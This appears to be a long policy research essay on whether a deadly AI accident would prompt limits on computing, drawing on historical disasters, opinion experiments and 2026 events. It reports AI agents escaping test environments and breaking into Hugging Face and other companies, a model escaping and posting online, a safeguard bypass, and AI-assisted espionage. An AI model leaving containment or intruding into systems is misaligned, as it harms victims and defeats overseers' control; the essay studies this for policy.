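Bucky suggested two reasons besides blame for the difference from Three Mile Island. Preparing for pandemics takes public money, while rules on reactors reduce growth without anyone seeing the loss. A country can also make its own reactors safe, but it cannot protect itself from pandemics on its own. Rules on AI would reduce growth in the same unseen way as rules on reactors, but AI is like a virus in that no country can protect itself alone, because somebody abroad can use a model to attack a hospital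 anywhere. National rules on AI are therefore easy to pass but less likely to work.

Blame also came too late to have much effect. By 2023, polls found that most Americans suspected a laboratory leak, but nobody had proved it and the emergency was over. President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

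Donald Hobson described how this might happen with AI in the 2022 discussion. If a nuclear warhead exploded in a city, some experts would say an AI had hacked the controls, while others would blame terrorists or an accident. A year later the case against the AI might be fairly convincing, but the explosion would no longer be news.

### What separates the cases

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
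|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear blame | Yes | Yes | Strong theory, with proof around the signing | No, the origin is still in dispute |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing institution | National regulator | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN Environment Programme | WHO |
| Ready remedy | Better training and design | Guidelines on warning and help | Limits on CFCs, with substitutes on the way | Many measures, but costly ones |
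| Aligned interests | The industry feared another accident | Every neighbour wanted early warning | The largest maker expected to gain | Governments put their own populations first |
| Result | Stricter national rules, no treaty | Two conventions in five months | Binding limits that later grew stricter | A treaty without enforcement |

We cannot tell from four famous cases which of these conditions are necessary, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists, as a research question, what makes a warning shot lead to effective change. But the number of deaths clearly explains very little about the response. Harm across borders seems to matter much more for treaties than for national rules, so the first response to an AI accident would probably be national.

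The technology researcher Mario Herger predicted in 2021 that people would take AI safety seriously only after an "AI Pearl Harbor" in which thousands of people died or hundreds of billions of euros were stolen (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event*). Three Mile Island suggests that a much smaller accident can be enough when people have somebody to blame and something they can do about it. Pearl Harbor is also a worrying precedent, because the American government responded partly by interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens.

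### The 2026 criteria and the three invented accidents

In August 2026, MIRI's technical team listed eight conditions for an AI accident to lead to an effective response. The accident must be likely to happen, visceral, sudden, unexpected and early enough. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and they must turn against further AI development. A worked-out policy must also be ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

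MIRI calls a response effective if it prevents superintelligence. An accident could lead to new surveillance without prompting such a response, so the list is stricter than the first three steps of the path require.

The three invented accidents are all sudden and shocking. The shock might be weaker than the number of deaths suggests, because many hospital patients are old, and Leosha Trushin argued in the 2022 discussion that people react more strongly when the victims are young. The cases differ on the other six conditions.

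| Condition | Case A: known company | Case B: lone attacker | Case C: secret developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, models under test have already got into real systems | Yes, the attack needs only a few rented chips | Less so, because training needs far more chips |
| Early enough | Perhaps, if few others have such a model | Doubtful, because anyone can copy the weights | Doubtful, because the model already exists |
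| Surprising | Less so since the break-ins of 2026 | Only if the damage is exceptional, since criminals often attack hospitals | Very |
| Attributed to AI | Easily | Partly, since the attacker shares the blame | Only if investigators find the developer |
| Turns people against AI development | Probably, starting with the company | Perhaps only against open-weight models | Perhaps, but it could also start a race |
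| Policy ready | Isolation of tests, incident reports, liability | Hospital security, customer checks | Chip registers and searches for hidden sites, mostly on paper |

Blame is easiest to assign in case A, where legislators can summon the company's executives to a hearing and ask for its logs. This resembles the accident lc had in mind, in which a large company's AI agents kill people and politicians compete to condemn the company. But the company could simply isolate its test machines, so a legislature that wanted to limit computing would have to argue that the model was too dangerous to train at all.

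Even in case A, investigators would have to show that the failure killed people. If 300 deaths were spread over 20 hospitals and five days, each hospital would have three extra deaths a day, which investigators would have to separate from its usual deaths. In 2020 a patient died after a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn her ambulance away. German prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but dropped that part of the inquiry because they could not show that the delay had caused her death. A company with good lawyers would also argue that nobody had shown the failure caused the deaths, and that the hospitals had neglected their security.

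In case B, people could blame the attacker or the hospital instead of the model. Case C may look like an ordinary cyberattack for months. If the developer turned out to be a foreign government, the public would probably be angry at that country, and few people would ask how much computing anyone should have.

### When an accident speeds AI up

A cyberattack that relied on AI would strengthen the case for AI that defends against cyberattacks. Anthropic made this argument in November 2025, after hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. It said the abilities the hackers had exploited were also crucial for defence. After a disaster in the hospitals, governments might therefore buy more AI, which would be reasonable if it worked. Repeated failures would eventually make people doubt that defenders could keep up, but one accident might not.

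The response to the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 concentrated on the victim. Criminals locked the billing computers of a company that supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. By contrast, few people outside the security world remember the 2015 attack in which hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for only a few hours. The hospital failures would disrupt ordinary life as the pipeline attack did and would also kill people, so the response would probably be at least as strong and directed mostly at hospital security.

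Limits on AI would be even harder to win after a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Epidemiologists might never establish that AI played a part, because a germ does not carry traces of the software used to design it. The attacker could have used several accounts or an open-weight model, and an AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations. Meanwhile researchers would be using AI to look for vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so many people would conclude that medicine needed more AI.

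Fear of a rival can have the same effect. The Soviet satellite Sputnik killed nobody in October 1957, but it alarmed Americans, and within a year Congress had voted large sums for scientific education. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Because a developer would suffer the same harm in either position, that harm does not affect its choice between leading and following. In this model, a warning shot that makes disaster look worse therefore does not reduce the incentive to race.

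The incentive to go first even grows if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 20% chance. They cannot both be right, but each would conclude that letting its rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk. The worse the disaster looks, the more important it seems to win.

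This result assumes that somebody will go ahead. A government that could stop both developers would remove the reason to hurry. The paper also makes an exception for an accident severe enough to lead to liability imposed from outside. National limits would apply to both developers only if they were in the same country.

### Experiments on public reaction

No one can observe what people would have thought if a past disaster had not happened, but experimenters can approximate this by showing invented attacks to some people and not to others. Most of the relevant experiments concern cyberterrorism, which is closest to case B because a human attacker chooses the target.

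In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks, some of them lethal. The reports made people feel more threatened, and those who felt threatened supported stricter rules. People who saw lethal attacks tended to want the government to warn citizens, while those who saw non-lethal attacks were more inclined to support oversight, so the deaths did not simply increase the demand for control.

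Deaths had a clearer effect on the desire to retaliate. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed similar reports to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only deadly ones produced strong support for military strikes on the attackers, and anger accounted for the effect.

Studies disagree about whether deaths from an attack increase support for surveillance. Jerusalem Multidisciplinary College's *Does mass surveillance really prevent cyberterrorism* describes experiments by Keren Snider and Daphna Canetti in which support rose only when people died, and not after financial or digital damage. But *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024), by Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues including Snider and Canetti, found in three countries that neither the type of attack nor whether it killed anyone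 affected support. Nationality mattered more. Israelis were generally the most supportive of all kinds of surveillance, the British strongly supported security cameras, and Americans were the most reluctant.

Fear may explain part of the contradiction. For *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (2025), 118 people experienced a lethal attack on an Israeli railway in virtual reality. Half experienced a bombing and half a cyberattack, while another 45 people formed a control group. People who saw little threat to the nation responded differently to the bombing and the cyberattack, while those who saw a great threat supported broad surveillance after either. With 59 people in each attack group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers also could not assign people a level of fear, so anxious people may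 have favoured surveillance beforehand. Still, if fear is what matters, a short news clip about invented deaths probably understates the effect of a real disaster that fills the news for weeks.

Real deaths have modestly changed opinions about self-driving cars. In surveys reported by Fortune (2016), consumer interest in self-driving fell by about three percentage points after news of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten. F&I Magazine's *Crashes shake faith in driverless vehicles* reports that the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the crashes of early 2018. These surveys had no control group, and people who are afraid to ride in a self-driving car may not want a law against such cars.

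Warnings about AI have produced larger immediate shifts. In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's study *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* asked 300 Americans for their views before and after they saw a news item about the dangers of AI. The share who wanted laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models rose from 24% to 39%. Support rose from 22% to 35% for a government ban on such training if the laboratories did not pause. This is direct evidence about limits on training, but it is weak. The study had no control group and did not measure whether the change lasted, and participants could easily guess which answer the organisers hoped for.

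People seem to care most about immediate, concrete harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people and found much more concern about immediate risks than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a similar conclusion. Lost jobs and damage to mental health were among the harms that raised concern. A hospital failure is also a concrete harm, and people could take it seriously without believing anything about superintelligence.

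Concern does not always lead to support for rules. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation based on a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear was important in winning support for a pause, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people thought it would work. Advocates of compute controls would therefore have to explain how counting chips protects a hospital, which is easier to do in case C than in case B.

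Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test with a real AI incident. The consultancy held focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The script for the first round cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The script for the second described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks began to seem plausible to them. Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds.

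The participants supported six measures, including government tests, mandatory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. None of these would have limited the size of domestic training runs or monitored people who rent computing power. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and one liberal woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Participants in the first round had supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the break-in mainly made the danger more believable to people who already wanted action.

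## What governments did after the AI break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that followed partially tested whether an AI accident would lead to a security state. AI models did alarming things that nobody had asked them to do, and officials had to respond, but nobody is known to have died. By December 2026, the companies had reached a voluntary accord with the US president, and the country's security agencies had taken on a larger role. Several bills remained unpassed, and Congress had put no limit on training.

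### Why the July break-in got attention

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents using two of them left the closed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the internet. These events closely resemble case A, except that nobody died. Meta reported a similar incident in August, and by autumn the companies had also disclosed intrusions into government websites.

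Earlier incidents had drawn much less reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work for Chinese state hackers. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported that its new Mythos model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages. The US government's biggest response to the Chinese attacks was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and it barely reacted to the other incidents.

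The essay suggests, as a suspicion rather than a finding, that the July break-in made a better story and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which people listen to, said it mattered. The Mexican thefts did far more damage, but the public learned of them from little-known security firms, and the Mythos escape was buried in a 244-page technical document. The essay also notes that the July break-in was more serious technically because OpenAI's model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

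Two other explanations seem at least as good. Human criminals or spies shared the blame for the Chinese and Mexican attacks, but only OpenAI and its models could be blamed for what happened in July. Washington had also spent much of June arguing over whether the government could withdraw a dangerous model, so politicians already had positions.

On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the break-in "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve its data.

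### Two models withdrawn in June

The most forceful government action of the year came before the break-ins. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. About two weeks later, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the flaw was narrow. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call the month's events an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight.

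The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it cut off every user in the world. A company that wanted to avoid another worldwide cutoff would have a reason to check its users' passports.

On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate". At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations for about two weeks.

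This episode suggests that a government can act without a disaster. Nobody had died, and Congress had passed no new law. A reported flaw was enough because officials could stretch an existing power to cover it. The controls applied to access to finished models, and did not prevent Anthropic from training the next one. They also lasted less than three weeks, which is weak evidence against the ratchet effect.

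Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Four House members from both parties asked what legal basis the controls had. Dean Ball, who had written most of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

### Three bills in three days

Between 21 and 23 July, members of Congress presented three bills on frontier models. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, but they had started work on the bills earlier. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies had heard of the break-in. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had released in June. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the third bill as part of a large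 package on the day OpenAI came forward. As Kingdon's account predicts, the event drew attention to proposals that already existed.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Developed with over $100 million of computing | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Able to do well at tasks that pose serious risks |
| Main power | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use | The National Security Agency (NSA) gets access 21 days before release |
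| Trigger | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control or resistance to oversight, all outside testing | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Any planned release |
| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable | No power to give orders |
| Fine per day | Up to $20 million for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation of an order | At least $100,000 for refusing access |

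### A kill switch with an exemption for tests

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would apply to companies that offer a covered model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to stop the model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the bill's $100 million threshold for training runs equals 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore cover somewhat smaller runs than the FRONTIER Act, although the number of operations needed to reach the threshold would rise as chip prices fell.

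After an incident, the homeland security secretary could order the company to act, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had obeyed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

On the most natural reading, the bill's shutdown power would not have applied to the break-in that Lieu cited when introducing the bill. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which could easily include that evaluation. A lawyer might still argue that the test ended when the agents escaped,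 because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. Another reason the power might not have applied is that the bill concerns technology that a company offers to others, and one of the two models was an unreleased prototype.

The exemption would also cover case A, even with 300 people dead. Congress could fix this by deleting a few words. The other two cases are harder to fix, because a shutdown order to the original developer would not affect the attacker's downloaded copy in case B, and the secret developer in case C has no customers or revenue.

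### The FRONTIER Act and a weaker rival

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, handles tests better because it requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exemption for testing. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin said the July escape was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

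The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. All frontier developers would publish reports on their models. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety plan, pay for an annual audit and join a public register. The largest would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

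The secretary could then suspend a model's development, which presumably includes training. This power comes closer to a limit on training than anything in the other July bills, but it applies to one model at a time and requires a written finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and the order would expire unless the secretary made a new finding.

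The bill has two important weaknesses. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it as training became more efficient. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects in California, New York and Illinois, which would leave people in those states less protected if a future administration enforced the federal law weakly.

In October Anthropic circulated a milder draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. Safety advocates criticised it sharply, and the company said it would reconsider the risk thresholds and the wording on state laws.

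### Warner's plan for the NSA

Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, access to frontier models before release. Developers would have to supply the weights and the software needed to run them. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. The NSA could suggest fixes, but developers could release the model without making them. The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days.

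A second Warner bill might do more to monitor computing, although he presented it as a measure on taxes, power and water. It would require every data centre with a demand of 25 megawatts or more to report its electricity use, and the government would publish the figures each year. The list would include every declared site that could handle on its own a training run of 10^26 operations drawing 40 megawatts.

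Warner's main bill would also set up a public register of frontier models. Like the register in the FRONTIER Act, it would have added very little in July, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already among the best-known AI developers in the world. Hugging Face spent several days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and a register would have given it only a list of obvious suspects. The link to OpenAI came from the company's own logs. Prompt incident reports would have helped more, as would a way to trace an agent back to whoever runs it.

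### The moratorium that was already waiting

Congress did have a proposal to limit computing itself. On 25 March, almost four months before the break-in became public, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including most sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could keep training AI in their existing data centres, but they would soon have little room to expand.

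The moratorium would last until Congress passed another law that expressly ended it. That law would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect against job losses, ensure union jobs at data centres, prevent a rise in electricity bills and allow a local veto over new sites. The bill would also ban exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The energy secretary could inspect data centres and issue subpoenas.

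Sanders's bill, the strictest limit on computing before Congress, lists extinction among the dangers of AI. It also quotes the software billionaire Larry Ellison's prediction of constant AI surveillance in which "citizens will be on their best behavior", so the bill came partly from fear of a surveillance state. But most of its conditions concern wages, wealth and electricity, and a break-in at a software company did little to strengthen the case for those.

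### How the Senate stopped the bills

By September the Senate had several more proposals. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sanders also wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

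On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, using a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have required a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request. He warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably until the new Congress met.

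By the end of the month, bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Warner. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) adds that the Senate passed another of his bills, on cybersecurity in health care. These are only two bills, but they fit the expectation that politicians find it easier to protect hospitals than to restrict AI companies.

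These failures do not show that most senators opposed control. A single objection blocked Kennedy's request, and the Senate's leaders could have overcome it by scheduling debate and an ordinary vote on the bill. They had little reason to, because elections were close and, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted, Trump opposed regulation. After 300 deaths, leaders would find it much harder to refuse a vote.

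None of the three July bills had become law by 5 December. As of early September, LegiScan's record for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only that the House had sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse.

### An accord and a task force

Pressure on the companies grew in September after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. In late September OpenAI chose to pause the training of its most capable models, which was the year's clearest interruption of frontier training. By its own account, it resumed on 1 October.

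Even voluntary restraint was challenged in court. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. In July, members of both parties had introduced a bill to clarify how antitrust law applies when AI companies share information about risks, which is a narrower question than whether they may agree to slow down.

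On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. He had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

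In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's deputies on the task force come from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission. He promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. On 16 October the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in tests and training (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They advised limiting what AI agents can reach on a network, a measure that would have been useful during the July break-ins.

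The FTC used its existing powers to subpoena documents about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to demand testimony from Anthropic's executives. California set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If it succeeded, it would place a binding condition on development without regulating chips.

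### The November elections

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The result combines the two subjects, so it counts voters angry about a new data centre next door together with voters who fear escaped models. It also doesn't show what either group wants the government to do.

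A Democratic majority makes hearings and subpoenas likely, but passing new laws will still be difficult. If Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding the veto will take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about procedure. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

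### The response abroad

In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The call is not binding, unlike the two conventions that followed Chernobyl. Also in September, an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill was introduced in Australia, whose government websites OpenAI's agents had entered.

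On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to negotiate while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The announcement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, lists its aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It does not list a cap on computing, so even if every member signed, the compact would be far from the halt that MIRI wants.

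Some governments also worry about American control. After the June withdrawals cut off users everywhere, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A government that depends on American models may want them to be safe without wanting Washington to be able to turn them off.

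### How far the path went

The first of the five steps happened only partly, because people blamed AI but nobody died. The second happened among officials and insiders. The evidence for this includes the bills, the attorneys general's letter and a July petition, signed by more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The evidence on the wider public is weaker, because the exit poll also covers data centres and the focus groups in July and August were small.

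The third step, limiting computing, mostly did not happen. The July bills use computing or ability to decide which models to cover, but none sets a general limit on training. The only proposal to stop the growth of computing dated from March and made no visible progress after the break-ins. The tighter chip rules of November came from the Nvidia scandal and rivalry with China. One likely reason governments did not limit computing is that such limits did not fit the problem, which was that known companies had failed to contain their own tests. A deadly version of case A would have the same cause, though a frightened legislature might turn to the moratorium anyway.

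No measure that passed extended monitoring to private persons, but the AI Kill Switch Act leaves some limited room for it. The homeland security secretary could identify an account, a user or a "use pattern" as a risk, and companies would need the ability to suspend it. That could help stop an attacker in case B, but it would also involve the government in judging what individuals do with AI. On the fifth step, we can't tell whether Congress would later repeal emergency powers, because it created none that year.

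Another reading of 2026 is that security agencies gained influence while safety laws failed, though the result is much less than a security state. The June order required the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models, and the NSA has since opened its AI centre. The head of national intelligence now runs the president's task force. But much of this began before the break-ins, and most of it is formally voluntary. Civilian agencies also gained work, and both they and the security agencies were dealing with a few large companies rather than the public.

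Critics should worry about how few checks there are. After June, every developer knows that the government can take a model off the market within days, so refusing a "voluntary" review is risky. This informal power has no published standard, fixed time limit or appeal procedure. The FRONTIER Act would have provided all three for orders based on catastrophic risk, and would have barred federal officials from restricting a frontier model on that ground in any other way. Officials could still have claimed a different ground, such as ordinary export control, but people who fear a security state had good reason to want the bill to pass.

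## Would limits on computing prevent the harm?

In 2026 Congress set no limit on the computing used to train AI, but it might set one after an accident that kills 300 people. The limit could still fail to prevent the next accident if that accident doesn't depend on a large training run, or if developers have learned to do the same work with fewer chips.

### The limits applied to the three cases

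Limits help most in case C. The secret developer needs thousands of chips for months, and a government that had tracked chips from the factory onwards could notice that some were missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden building may be hard to find. If the authorities found the missing chips, they could stop the training run before a dangerous model existed.

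In case A, the authorities already know where the company's chips are. A meter on every chip would have recorded an ordinary training run followed by an ordinary test, because the problem was the test machines' connection to the internet. A cap on training would have prevented the deaths if it had ruled out a model of that size, but disconnecting the test machines would also have prevented them and been far less burdensome. A compute threshold could help indirectly, if the law used it to decide which companies must isolate their tests.

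Limits on training do almost nothing to address case B. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To prevent this attack by limiting computing, a government would have had to stop the open-weight model before its developer published the weights.

Even then, the level of the limit would matter. MIRI's proposed ban would have stopped the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, but a law with the usual threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered it, because its training took only about a thirtieth of that. Once a model's weights are published, it is hard to contain. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The University of Toronto's experiment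 with a worm powered by publicly available models suggests that attackers may not need a frontier company's help.

### When sixteen chips are enough

Case C assumes that training a dangerous model takes a lot of hardware, which may not remain true. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, so a convenient test of the assumption is whether sixteen H100s could train a dangerous model.

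An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training until recently. At 40% use, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^23 a year, so they would need five years to reach 10^24. The chip is about twice as fast in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now use, which would cut the time to two and a half years. MIRI's figure is two years.

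But an ability that takes 10^24 operations today will take fewer later, because researchers keep finding better methods and better data. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, after four years it will be 81 times smaller, or about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The same sixteen chips could then do the work in 22 days.

The threefold rate is a common rule of thumb, but probably too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6, though other plausible assumptions give anything from 1 to 50. MIRI's 60-fold estimate is the highest, but it covers only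 catching up with existing models.

The best single estimate is probably from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, this one tries to include the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. It is still a guess, as its author acknowledges.

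The next table applies four of these rates to a model that takes 10^24 operations today.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Operations needed after four years | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until sixteen H100s can do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 × 10^22 | 113 days | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days | 2.6 |
| 6-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 33 hours | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^20 | 4 hours | 1.3 |

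At Epoch AI's central rate, the exemption for small clusters would stop being safe after about 15 months. A legislature that took a year to pass the law would have about three months before it had to revise it.

But these rates cannot continue. At 50-fold a year, sixteen chips would need only 25 seconds after four years, which is not credible. Evidence also suggests that small developers gain less from better methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at different sizes and found that most of the measured gains came from two changes, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both changes help more as training runs grow. At 10^16 operations, progress over ten years might be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole.

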